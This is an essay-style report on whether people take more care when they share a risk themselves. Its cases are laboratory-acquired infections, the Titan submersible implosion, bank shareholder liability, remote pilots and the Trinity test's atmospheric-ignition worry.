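Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens used to face much worse odds. Howard Ricketts and Stanislaus von Prowazek both died of infections they caught during their research, Ricketts in 1910 and Prowazek in 1915. *Rickettsia prowazekii*, the bacterium that causes epidemic typhus, was named after them to honour their sacrifice (Blacksell, Le and colleagues, 2024, *Gaps and inconsistencies in the current knowledge and implementation of biosafety*). Prowazek almost certainly knew that typhus killed people who studied it, but he continued his research at a time when the disease was also killing many people outside laboratories.

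Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a related disease, caused 63 recorded laboratory infections before 1940, 11 of them fatal. Scrub typhus killed eight of the 25 laboratory workers known to have caught it between 1931 and 2000, all eight before antibiotics were available. Antibiotics would have saved lives even if nobody had become more careful, so a falling death toll is poor evidence of restraint.

Q fever, another bacterial disease, spread beyond the people who had chosen to work with it. In 1940, 15 of the 153 people who worked in one building of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed pneumonia from it within 54 days. Only one laboratory in the building was handling the bacterium. Blacksell, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*, cite estimates that a dose of between one and 15 inhaled bacteria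 is enough to infect half of the people who receive it. A leak too small to notice can therefore infect people in other rooms.

The NIH then had a larger outbreak. Between December 1945 and May 1946, 47 people caught Q fever in a single building, including some who had visited only briefly. Nobody in the Q fever laboratory caught it, because almost all of its staff had already had the disease or were immune. The people who controlled the work were now among the safest in the building, so concern for their own health could no longer do much to protect others there. There is no evidence that this made them careless. In 1947 the NIH had a laboratory designed specifically for microbiological safety, seven years after the first outbreak and one year after the second.

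### Cabinets, vaccines and reporting

Robert Koch, the German bacteriologist who identified the cause of tuberculosis, was much quicker to protect himself. Once he could link diseases to particular bacteria, he handled the bacteria inside a glazed box with oilcloth sleeves for his arms, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. This was in the late nineteenth century, soon after the first reports of illness among laboratory staff. Like Williams with his X-rays, he understood the hazard and took precautions without waiting for a rule.

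Most of his colleagues did not follow him. Laboratory workers commonly measured liquids by sucking them up a glass tube, and sometimes swallowed them. About fifty caught typhoid between 1885 and 1915, mostly in this way or by inhaling droplets, and six died. To give up the habit, each worker needed little more than a rubber bulb. A German safety manual advised against the practice in 1919, yet Manheim and Lewis list an explicit warning about it among the advances that followed a 1973 conference at Asilomar, California.

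Safety cabinets also took decades to appear. Lab Manager's *Evolution of Biological Safety Cabinets* dates the first formal description of one to 1943. The cabinet drew air inwards, away from the operator, and burned it before release. That year Hubert Kaempf, a soldier at the US Army's biological weapons laboratories at Camp Detrick, Maryland, built the first prototype of a Class III cabinet, a sealed box that the operator reaches into through fixed gloves.

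Camp Detrick went on to do much of the early work on biosafety. Its staff grew pathogens in vessels of up to 10,000 litres and deliberately turned microbes into fine mists, so ordinary laboratory habits would have been extremely dangerous there. Arnold Wedum, its director of industrial health and safety, had a staff of 25 to 30. In April 1955 he opened the first biological safety conference, which 14 people from three Army laboratories attended. Barbeito and Kruse's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* describes how his staff investigated after someone dropped glass dishes containing the bacterium that causes tularaemia. Two people fell ill, and three more had infections too mild to notice. The investigators dropped 20 dishes of a much less dangerous bacterium in the same way, and their air samplers picked it up in a hallway 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released less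 of it, so the laboratories switched to plastic and changed how they cleaned up spills.

It is harder to tell whether the people at risk asked for any of this. Barbeito and Kruse, who were safety specialists, give their own profession much of the credit, but they also report that staff cooperated well and knew that nobody would punish them for admitting an accident. Even so, New York University statisticians who studied the base's illnesses and accidents could not identify the main causes. By 1960 infections had fallen substantially, which the safety staff attributed to better experimental vaccines. Vaccines were in one respect the easiest protection for researchers to accept, because they let researchers keep working exactly as before.

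Safety cabinets changed how people worked, and some disliked them. The second instalment of Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, which covers 1966 to 1977, includes an account by a speaker from the National Cancer Institute's safety programme of laboratories that studied cancer viruses in 1971. According to the speaker, most of the researchers thought they should not be exposed to viruses that caused cancer in animals, but many employees found the Class II cabinet too restrictive. This type blows filtered air down over the work, so it also keeps stray microbes out of the experiment. That benefit probably helped to win over people who would not have used the cabinet for their own safety.

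Laboratories now use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to the organism. At the first level, people can work at an open bench. The third adds sealed rooms, air that flows inwards, and filters on the exhaust. The fourth is for the most dangerous pathogens, many of which have no treatment. For a long time American laboratories could largely choose whether to follow such standards. The National Academies, which advise the US government, reported that the national code was voluntary and that no national regulator oversaw laboratories operating within a single state.

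About seventy years passed between the first recorded infections and Wedum's conference, nearly three times as long as British radiologists took to write their rules. Most of these diseases appear within days or weeks, so latency cannot explain the delay. One reason may be that people could not tell which act had caused an illness. A radiologist with burned hands knew they had been in the beam, but a bacteriologist with typhoid might have caught it from food. Individuals such as Koch protected themselves early, but general improvement depended on institutions that could pay people to trace infections and test equipment. The institution that did most was a weapons programme, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* dates governments' strong interest in the subject to the 1950s, when the risks of such programmes became apparent.

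### Who gets infected

Since 2016, Canada has required licensed laboratories to report every accident that could have infected someone with a human pathogen. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) analysed 322 such incidents, in which 668 people were at risk. Nine of them (1.3%) became infected: six technicians, two students and a hospital aide who did maintenance work. Four caught *Salmonella* and two *E. coli*, and none passed the infection on.

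None of the nine was the head of a laboratory. That is to be expected, since laboratory heads usually spend less time at the bench, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the study does not give the jobs of the other 659 people. If the pattern is general, the people most at risk can wear gloves and follow procedures but seldom choose the organism or decide whether to buy a better safety cabinet. They have more control than the dial painters had and face much less danger.

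El Jaouhari and colleagues suggest that inexperience may not be a risk factor, because most of the nine infected workers had a good education, years of experience or both. That does not follow without knowing how experienced the uninfected workers were. They also found that only four of the nine infections came from incidents that anyone noticed at the time. Investigators looked for the causes of the other five after the workers fell ill, and never found the cause of two. Workers who do not notice an accident cannot respond by taking preventive drugs or staying away from other people, however much they fear infection.

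*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 incidents and two suspected infections for that year, with a rate of 3.8 incidents per 100 licences. One licence can cover many workers, so even Canada's unusually thorough reporting system does not give the risk to an individual.

### Infections that reach other people

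Most laboratory infections don't spread beyond the infected worker. Among the roughly 2,400 illnesses they found, Harding and Byers recorded only 19 cases in which a worker infected someone outside the laboratory, and eight in which the disease then spread to another person. But a few pathogens can spread widely, and for these the average is little help in estimating the worst case.

In 2004 two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease that had caused an international epidemic the year before. Azaki and colleagues trace their infections to virus that someone had tried but failed to inactivate completely, so the researchers may have thought it was harmless. The two researchers infected six or eleven other people, depending on the source, and the mother of one of the researchers died. The danger was already known, because laboratory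 workers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS in 2003.

Other escapes harmed people who had no part in the research. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at Birmingham's medical school and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. The following year, anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk killed more than 100 people, by Manheim and Lewis's count. They also attribute the influenza of 1977–78, which infected millions, to an accident, but leave open what kind of programme caused it.

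A researcher's own chance of dying from an infection depends on how deadly it is, not on whether it can spread. Someone who fears only for himself therefore has no more reason to be careful with a virus that could start an epidemic than with an equally deadly one that could not. Concern for family and colleagues gives him some further reason to be careful, but most people at risk in an epidemic are strangers. Other biologists suspended recombinant DNA experiments, and later research on bird flu, largely because of this wider danger.

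When a laboratory worker catches a disease that can spread, reporting it quickly is the best way to protect other people, and it also helps the worker get treatment. Manheim and Lewis explain why self-interest often discourages reporting even so. Workers expect blame even when they took every precaution, laboratories may lose funding, and the governments that sponsor them fear embarrassment. In 2004 three researchers at Boston University developed tularaemia, supposedly because they had not followed safety procedures, and the university was criticised for failing to report an infection properly. Tularaemia does not pass from person to person, so the delay did not put the city at risk of an epidemic, but the same reasons for keeping quiet would apply to a disease that does.

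## The Titan submersible: a chief executive aboard his own vessel

Stockton Rush chose nearly everything about the vessel that killed him, unlike laboratory workers, who seldom choose the organism that may infect them. Rush ran OceanGate, a small American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. He directed the design of its submersible, the Titan, sold places aboard and was one of its two trained pilots. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a descent, killing Rush, the French Titanic expert Paul-Henri Nargeolet and three customers: Hamish Harding, Shahzada Dawood and Dawood's 19-year-old son Suleman.

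Three official reports cover the accident: the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026). The Coast Guard found that Rush "exerted full control" over the company's operations and engineering (quoted in Fox News, *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*). Its investigators think he would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived, according to Michigan Public (2025). Rush was exposed to the danger, had been warned about it and was in charge, a combination that applied to nobody at US Radium.

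### The warnings and the responses

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in the first carbon-fibre hull, meaning that layers were separating and the material was full of small holes. He could see this in the ends that workers had cut off, which he later compared to Swiss cheese. In a conversation that Rush recorded on 19 January, Rush acknowledged that Lochridge had serious concerns about the vessel's basic safety. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

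Members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body outside OceanGate, drafted the next warning, a letter to Rush. They wrote that the company's "experimental" approach could have results ranging from minor to catastrophic. Dozens of people in the industry signed the letter, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* dates to 27 March 2018. The society never formally sent it, but one signatory told investigators that Rush had received it.

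The letter urged him to follow the rules of a classification society, an independent body such as DNV or Lloyd's Register that checks a vessel's plans, watches the critical tests and inspects the vessel regularly afterwards. OceanGate had originally planned to have the Titan certified, and its first director of engineering, Tony Nissen, said that Rush was paying for it himself. Rush gave it up in 2018 because he thought it would take too long and he was short of money. He told the signatory that certification was "too expensive" and "not doable". In a blog post the following February, OceanGate called bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation "an anathema to rapid innovation". It also argued that certification does not ensure that a crew follows safe procedures on each dive. That is true, but the Titan was lost because of its hull, which a classification society would have examined.

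During test dives in the Bahamas in 2019, people aboard heard cracking sounds, and in June an employee found a hairline crack in the hull that had started at a delamination. Nissen told Rush that the hull was "done" and refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition. OceanGate dismissed him shortly afterwards, but it also cancelled the expedition, sent the hull for testing and scrapped it. Customers did not dive to the Titanic until 2021. So Rush did show restraint by delaying the dives, studying the damage and replacing the hull. Fear for his own life may have partly motivated him, though diving despite a visible crack and an engineer's refusal would also have been hard to explain to customers or a court.

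In 2020 OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models of the replacement hull. The NTSB reports that one imploded at a pressure equivalent to 2,800 metres and that the company stopped the other test at 2,500, when failure was clearly coming. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada gives failure depths of 3,000 and 3,300 metres. On either account, neither model could have withstood the pressure at the Titanic's depth. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed its manufacturing method, but it never tested a model made the new way. It tested the full-sized hull to the pressure at about 4,200 metres. An international standard from 2019 calls for a test at 1.25 times the maximum working pressure, which is roughly the pressure at 5,000 metres for a vessel rated to 4,000.

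The Titan reached the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. On 15 July 2022, as it came up from one of these dives, people inside it and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Customers and staff were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan returned to the wreck twice that month. It then spent much of the winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland. By the time of the fatal dive, OceanGate no longer had a director of engineering.

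### How the hull weakened

Most deep-diving submersibles carry their crew in a sphere of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Rush wanted a lighter craft with room for five, so he used a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Carbon fibres are strongest when pulled, but they tend to bend under compression, and the resin around them has to hold them straight.

The Titan's wall consisted of five layers, each about an inch thick, glued one around another. After the accident the NTSB examined off-cuts and found wrinkles, small holes and gaps in the glue. Workers had ground some of the wrinkles flat, which cuts through the fibres. A gap of this kind can grow a little each time the sea squeezes the hull and then releases it, until neighbouring layers come apart. Separation matters because a plate's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness. If a plate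 splits into two loose halves, their combined stiffness is

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

of what it was. A separated part of the wall can therefore buckle at a pressure that the intact wall would have withstood, and once it buckles, the separation spreads.

The NTSB concluded that local buckling of this kind destroyed the Titan. According to gCaptain, the Coast Guard thought the failure probably began at a glued joint near the front or in the hull close to it. Investigators also differ over the timing. The NTSB thinks the bang in July 2022 marked a delamination and that the hull was damaged further in the next 11 months, perhaps by water freezing in it or by rough towing. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks damage probably built up with every deep dive. It calculated that a hull as weak as the weakest sample could have used up more than 82% of its fatigue life before the last descent, whereas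 one as strong as the strongest sample should have survived. Because the samples differed so much, Rush could not have known how many dives the hull had left.

### Why the monitoring system did not save it

Rush tried to manage this uncertainty with acoustic sensors, which were meant to show when the hull was wearing out by picking up the sound of fibres cracking. According to OceanGate's last director of engineering, 30 noises in one dive triggered a yellow warning and 50 triggered a red one, at which the pilot had to turn back. But the count reset to zero on each dive, and OceanGate had set the limits using earlier hulls made by different methods. Three of the eight sensors recorded nothing during the 2022 dives that the NTSB reviewed. Even a correct alarm might have come too late, since it could take three and a half hours to surface and get everyone out through a dome that opened only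 from outside. OceanGate never abandoned a dive because of an alert, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The other sensors, called strain gauges, measured how much the hull deformed under pressure, and they detected the damage. On the dives after the bang, some readings were abnormal near the surface but returned to normal deeper down, as would be expected if water pressure was pushing separated layers back together. The NTSB saw this when it plotted strain against depth. OceanGate missed it because it had plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. The company therefore had the evidence it needed, 11 months before the implosion, to retire the hull.

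Rush had been a flight-test engineer on the F-15, but he could not properly use test pilots' method of checking each measurement against a prediction, because OceanGate had never tested a hull of this design to failure. It therefore did not know what readings to expect shortly before a collapse. The Titan's final text message reported only that the crew had dropped two weights, and the vessel imploded about five seconds after the message reached the surface. The sensor data from the dive were lost, so nobody knows whether an alarm came on.

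### Exposure as evidence of safety

Rush sold places on dives that he joined himself, so his customers knew he would die with them if the hull failed. This was more reassuring than any brochure. He also cited his own stake in the dives' safety to his staff. In the recorded conversation with Lochridge, he said that he had no wish to die and thought the dives would be among the safest things he ever did.

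A builder's willingness to board his vessel shows that he believes it is safe, but it is good evidence of safety only if he could recognize an unsafe one. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a hull is unsafe, and the builder always boards a safe hull. If the builder would detect half of the unsafe hulls and refuse to board them, seeing him aboard should lower the customer's estimate to about 5%. If he cannot tell safe hulls from unsafe ones, the estimate should stay at 10%. Rush was close to the second case because he had never measured how strong his hull was or how long it would last.

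Nissen, who had designed the first Titan, would not dive in it because, he said, he did not trust the operations crew. A customer would probably have learned more from his refusal than from Rush's confidence, but customers met the people who had stayed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada names several employees who left or were dismissed after raising safety concerns or disagreeing with Rush. As such people left, those willing to work on the Titan were increasingly people who already believed in it, so their agreement became weaker evidence that it was safe.

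Rush reassured people with claims about the Titan as well as by diving in it himself. The U.S. Coast Guard found that he had misrepresented it as indestructible, citing unconfirmed safety margins, and that this gave passengers and regulators a false sense of safety. The Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds ‘glaring disparities’ in safety protocols* reports that he claimed partnerships with Boeing and NASA that never existed. That is slightly overstated, since Boeing had produced a preliminary hull design and OceanGate had an agreement with NASA. But the Coast Guard also found that OceanGate had not followed Boeing's specifications for making and testing the hull. Rush's willingness to dive must have made such claims easier to believe, though nobody can say by how much.

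There is less reason to think that Rush's exposure made officials more lenient, because most of them never looked closely. OceanGate did not register the Titan in any country. Canadian officials treated it as cargo on its support ship, and neither the Coast Guard nor the workplace-safety agency could recall any contact about Lochridge's complaint. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels. When a technician who had served in the Coast Guard objected to taking their money under that name, Rush replied that if the Coast Guard became a problem he would "buy himself a congressman", according to the technician's testimony. The technician resigned. Rush's exposure probably did more to weaken scrutiny inside the company, where doubters had to argue with a man who was risking his own life in the vessel.

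### What can be learned from one case

Rush had an enormous amount to lose, but he seems to have thought the risk was tiny. He also had reason to want to believe this, because OceanGate was short of money and abandoning the hull might have ended the company. He did respond to failures he could see, such as the crack in the hull, which he replaced. In 2021 the front dome fell off with people inside because OceanGate had been fastening it with only four bolts to save time, and after that the company used all 18. He did much less about dangers that someone had to infer from off-cuts, small models or a graph. Early radiologists similarly guarded against burns long before they guarded against cancer.

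Much of what is known about Stockton Rush's attitude to safety comes from former employees who had fallen out with him, and he died aboard the Titan and cannot answer them. Others who worked on the last expedition said that safety was a priority. The physical evidence and his own recording support the critics on the main points. But the Titan is well known because it failed, and a single failure cannot show how builders usually behave when they ride in their own craft.

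Patrick Lahey, the head of Triton Submarines, also dived in a vessel his company had built, but an outside body, DNV, certified his. The vessel was the Limiting Factor, a two-person submersible built for the American explorer Victor Vescovo. In 2019 Lahey took it to the deepest part of the ocean, nearly 11 kilometres down, on several dives, one of them with a DNV specialist as his passenger. It later visited the Titanic. Certification was easier for Lahey because he used a titanium sphere, a design that inspectors understood, but his example still shows that a builder could do something new at great depth and accept outside checks.

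Lahey and Rush both risked their lives in their own vessels, so personal risk alone cannot explain why only one sought certification. Triton's business was selling submersibles, and a certificate helps to sell them. The NTSB lists nine submersibles other than the Titan that could dive to 4,000 metres, and all nine came under a classification society or a military standard. None carried paying passengers, and several belonged to navies or governments, so their builders may have accepted inspection because the customer required it.

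## Comparisons with a control group: liable bankers and pilots on the ground

Rush and Lahey both dived in their own vessels, so their cases cannot show how they would have behaved if only other people had been at risk. Nobody would run an experiment with deadly machines to find out, but American lawmakers created something close to one for bankers when they changed how much of a banker's property his creditors could take. The risk to the bankers was financial ruin.

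### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Under older marriage law, a husband generally took control of his wife's property, and if his bank failed, creditors could pursue her property as well as his. During the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. In New England, these laws limited the liability of bankers who married afterward but not of those who had married earlier. Two men could therefore run similar banks in the same economy while only one risked his wife's property.

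*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared such bankers between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

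This is better evidence than any of the earlier cases provide, because few men choose when to marry based on the risk of a bank failure. The bankers who married later were probably younger on average, and youth might explain some of their risk-taking, but it would not easily explain why the effects grew with the amount of protection. The more exposed bankers showed a mild form of restraint, in that they stayed in business and lent more carefully.

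### Shareholders who could lose their money twice

From the 1860s, federal law imposed double liability on the shareholders of nationally chartered banks. If a bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could also have to pay up to $100 towards the bank's debts. State-chartered banks followed state law. By 1930 most states also imposed double liability, but some had ordinary limited liability, under which shareholders could lose only what they had invested. Managers and directors often owned large stakes, so double liability applied to many of the people who decided on loans.

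A simple example shows why it might make them careful. Suppose a bank has $90 from depositors and $10 from shareholders, and ignore interest. It can make safe loans that will leave it with $102, or risky loans with an even chance of leaving it with $120 or $80. The risky loans are worse, since they are worth only $100 on average. The shareholders keep whatever remains after the bank repays its depositors:

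| Shareholders' result | Safe loans | Risky loans succeed | Risky loans fail | Risky loans, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $12 | $30 | $0 | $15 |
| Double liability | $12 | $30 | −$10 | $10 |

Shareholders with limited liability gain by choosing the worse loans, because depositors bear the last $10 of the loss. Shareholders do better with the safe loans if they have double liability.

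Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, tested this idea with data from 1900 to 1915. The sample was 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri, according to Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*. Banks under stricter liability had less volatile share and asset values and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets when their net worth fell. This matters because an owner with limited liability whose stake is almost gone has little left to lose from a gamble. The study also followed 27 Californian banks that moved from unlimited to double liability between 1909 and 1915, as Salter, Veetil and White (2017) describe in *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. Because these banks were all in one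 state, differences between states cannot explain any change in their risk-taking.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared whole states over a longer period, from 1892 to 1930. States with double liability had fewer bank failures in normal times, and their banks held more capital and more cash or similar assets. But in banking crises, particularly in 1930, states with limited liability had fewer failures. This casts doubt on the hope that exposure will prevent rare disasters, since a crisis is when earlier caution should help.

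Aldunate and colleagues found the opposite for the Great Depression, using data on individual banks and a closer match. They paired limited-liability states with neighbouring double-liability states in the same district of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), and compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size. They counted a bank as distressed if it closed, temporarily suspended business, sold itself to another bank or had to raise emergency capital. Distress was 29% more common under limited liability. Double liability therefore went with about 22% less distress, which is a substantial effect but leaves most of the distress in place. Permanent closures were 20% more common under limited liability, and takeovers 69% more common.

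Shareholders made the extra payment only after a bank had failed, so the rule must have worked by changing how people behaved, and those people may have included depositors as well as owners. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) examined this possibility in New York, which had double liability, and New Jersey, which did not. National banks had double liability in both states, so they served as a check on other differences between the two. From 1925 to mid-1929, double liability made no significant difference to how much cash or capital banks held. Once the Depression began, banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months on average. Depositors who could claim against the shareholders had less reason to withdraw their money, but also less reason to watch what the bank was doing.

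Aldunate and colleagues also found that the two kinds of bank had similar levels of borrowing and cash in 1928. They suspect that the limited-liability banks had made riskier loans, which would not show up in those figures, or had gambled after their first losses. They think depositors left these banks because the banks were in worse condition. If Anderson and colleagues are right, some of the 29% reflects calmer depositors rather than more careful owners. The New England study is less open to this doubt because it is based on the loans themselves.

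Other results are mixed. British banks whose shareholders had more liability appear to have taken less risk between 1878 and 1912, according to *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I*. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, likewise found that liability reduced risk-taking in the United States. But the economic historian Bodenhorn found that when regulators increased shareholders' liability, banks borrowed more relative to their capital. The extra borrowing may not have been reckless, since depositors can reasonably lend more to a bank whose owners have promised to cover part of its losses.

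Some liable owners did more than lend carefully and closed their banks. Hendrickson (2014), in *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*, cites research showing that while double liability was in force, far more banks closed voluntarily than were forced to close by insolvency. Owners who closed a weak bank early avoided having to pay for its failure. Hendrickson and Salter et al. both favour stricter liability, but Salter et al. concede that this evidence is inconclusive, because deposit insurance and other changes later reduced both voluntary and forced closures.

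### Chief executives in the 2008 crisis

In the best-known general argument for this kind of rule, *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) consider rare losses and argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should bear some of the damage. A fund that faces a 2% chance of ruin every year has about an 82% chance of surviving for ten years, and its manager can collect a bonus in each of them. Outsiders cannot see the danger from the fund's record, and the person who created the risk can usually hide it from an inspector. Taleb and Sandis admire the Babylonian law of Hammurabi, which put a builder to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. They expect exposure to the damage to deter people who would knowingly pass a risk to others and, like a crash that takes a bad driver off the road, to eventually remove people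 who have fooled themselves about the risk.

The financial crisis of 2008 looks like a good test of whether sharing in losses makes people careful, because many bank chief executives had a large part of their wealth in their own bank's shares. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' incentives were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives did not reduce their holdings before or during the crisis, so they lost enormous sums.

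This can be reconciled with the older studies because the chief executives were exposed to the shareholders' losses, while the New England bankers and the double-liability shareholders were also exposed to some of the depositors' losses. In the example above, a manager with limited liability does better on average from the risky loans whether he owns 1% of the bank or 20%, because owning more shares multiplies his gains and losses equally. A cautious man with most of his fortune in the bank might still prefer the safe loans, but owning shares does not by itself make him liable for losses beyond their value. Taleb and Sandis add that managers keep the bonuses they received in good years, so even a large fall in the value of their shares overstates their loss from a disaster.

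The chief executives also seem not to have expected the crisis. Holding on to their shares does not prove confidence, since selling might have alarmed other investors, but an executive who foresaw his bank's collapse would still have had strong reasons to sell. Like Rush, they had a great deal to lose and probably thought they were unlikely to lose it.

Finally, nobody assigned these executives their shares at random. In a footnote, Taleb and Sandis concede that overconfident chief executives may invest unusually heavily in their own companies and then take more risk. The executives who invested most could then be the least careful, even if owning shares made each of them slightly more careful. The New England comparison largely avoids this problem because a banker's exposure depended on when he had married. The same bias may affect any comparison in which people choose their own exposure,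 including one between submersible builders who board their craft and builders who don't.

### How far losing money resembles dying

Taleb and Sandis think a financial penalty is enough if it is large enough to deter, even if it does not match the harm. They cite the Talmud's discussion of "eye for eye", which includes the example of a blind man who puts out someone else's eye. He could not lose his sight as punishment, so the rule must allow other kinds of compensation.

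If people responded in proportion to what they stood to lose, the threat of death would restrain them much more than liability for a second $100 per share. Death is also harder to escape than liability. According to Hendrickson, regulators collected only a little over half of what they demanded from liable shareholders between 1865 and 1934, partly because many shareholders were bankrupt.

Bankers had advantages that Slotin and Rush lacked, though. They had seen other banks fail, and they knew from the law roughly what a failure would cost them. They could also reduce their risk gradually by refusing doubtful loans, and still make a profit on the others. The banking studies therefore show that exposure can change behaviour when the danger is familiar and caution sacrifices little profit. They provide much weaker support for expecting the same response when the danger has never occurred and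 avoiding it might mean giving up the whole business.

Katja Grace points out that most of the harm of extinction falls on other people. Similarly, once a banker is bankrupt, losing another million dollars of his depositors' money costs him nothing. In this respect, someone who risks human extinction is like a shareholder with limited liability.

Exposure also cannot gradually remove reckless people when the danger is extinction, because that process requires survivors. A bad driver's crash makes the road safer only because other drivers survive it. Taleb and Sandis are stricter about risks to a whole system, where they think "some decisions should never be taken by a certain class of people".

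### Pilots who stay on the ground

Remotely piloted aircraft seem to offer the same comparison, with death in place of money. A serious crash will probably kill a pilot in the cockpit but leave a remote pilot unharmed. Aviation writers say the remote pilot lacks "shared fate". *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’*, in the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine AEROSPACE, discusses aircraft that carry people but are flown from the ground. It warns that the amount of risk a remote pilot is willing to accept could have severe consequences for the people on board. It suggests recreating some of the experience of being aboard for the pilot, with vibration, engine noise, glare, even the smell of smoke, and perhaps a virtual-reality headset.

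The worry is reasonable, but accident data cannot show whether it is justified. Remote pilots usually have a narrower view than pilots in a cockpit. They cannot feel the aircraft shake, and their commands take time to arrive, so they may crash more often however much they care. Designers can leave out backup systems when there is no crew to protect, and commanders can send the aircraft on missions they would consider too dangerous for a crew. Both choices may result from having no one on board, but the pilot does not make them. The accident categories also differ in practice, because the US Air Force grades accidents by cost and by injury, and a remotely piloted aircraft has no crew to injure.

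Adding the magazine's sensory cues would not settle the question either. If remote pilots then had fewer accidents, the vibration might have made them feel endangered, or it might have told them sooner that an engine was failing. A fairer test would compare pilots flying the same type of aircraft from the cockpit and from the ground, on the same missions and with the same information. The US Air Force's QF-16, a converted fighter, can be flown either way. But with no pilot on board it is mainly used as a missile target, so the number of aircraft lost would not show how careful its remote pilots are.

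## The Trinity test and the calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

In 1942 American physicists considered whether the heat of an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody would have been safe, including the physicists themselves. They decided that it could not happen, and on 16 July 1945 they exploded the first bomb in New Mexico, in the test that Oppenheimer named Trinity. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks this was the first time anyone had seriously considered such a possibility. It is therefore the earliest test of how people behave when they fully share the risk.

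### From Berkeley to the New Mexico desert

Fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers stars, needs enormous heat. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) describes a meeting in July 1942, when Oppenheimer gathered a few leading theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. By the traditional account, they settled that question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on a hydrogen bomb. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air.

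Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory and was then his superior. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes him taking a train from Berkeley that summer to see Compton at his holiday home on a lake in Michigan. They agreed they needed experiments to rule out the danger. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos in July 1943. That must be a year too late, because people who were at Berkeley date Teller's question to 1942.

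While Oppenheimer was away, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked through the problem. He recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. Robert Serber, who was also at the meeting, likewise says in his preface to *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that the question was open for only a few hours. But Compton talked about it, and it got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent the question back to the physicists.

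Bethe and Serber were recalling events from about fifty years earlier, and the wartime calculation is only partly documented. Emil Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, which remains unpublished. The report that people usually cite, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, 13 months after the test. It probably follows the wartime reasoning, but it doesn't establish how much of that reasoning was complete by July 1945. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make Trinity look riskier.

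At the test, people mostly treated the possibility of igniting the atmosphere as a joke. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, was annoyed when Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Slashdot quotes Groves's complaint from a recent oral history. Bethe thought Fermi was trying to relieve the tension. The odds would have revealed little about anyone's real fears, because nobody could have collected their winnings if the world had been destroyed.

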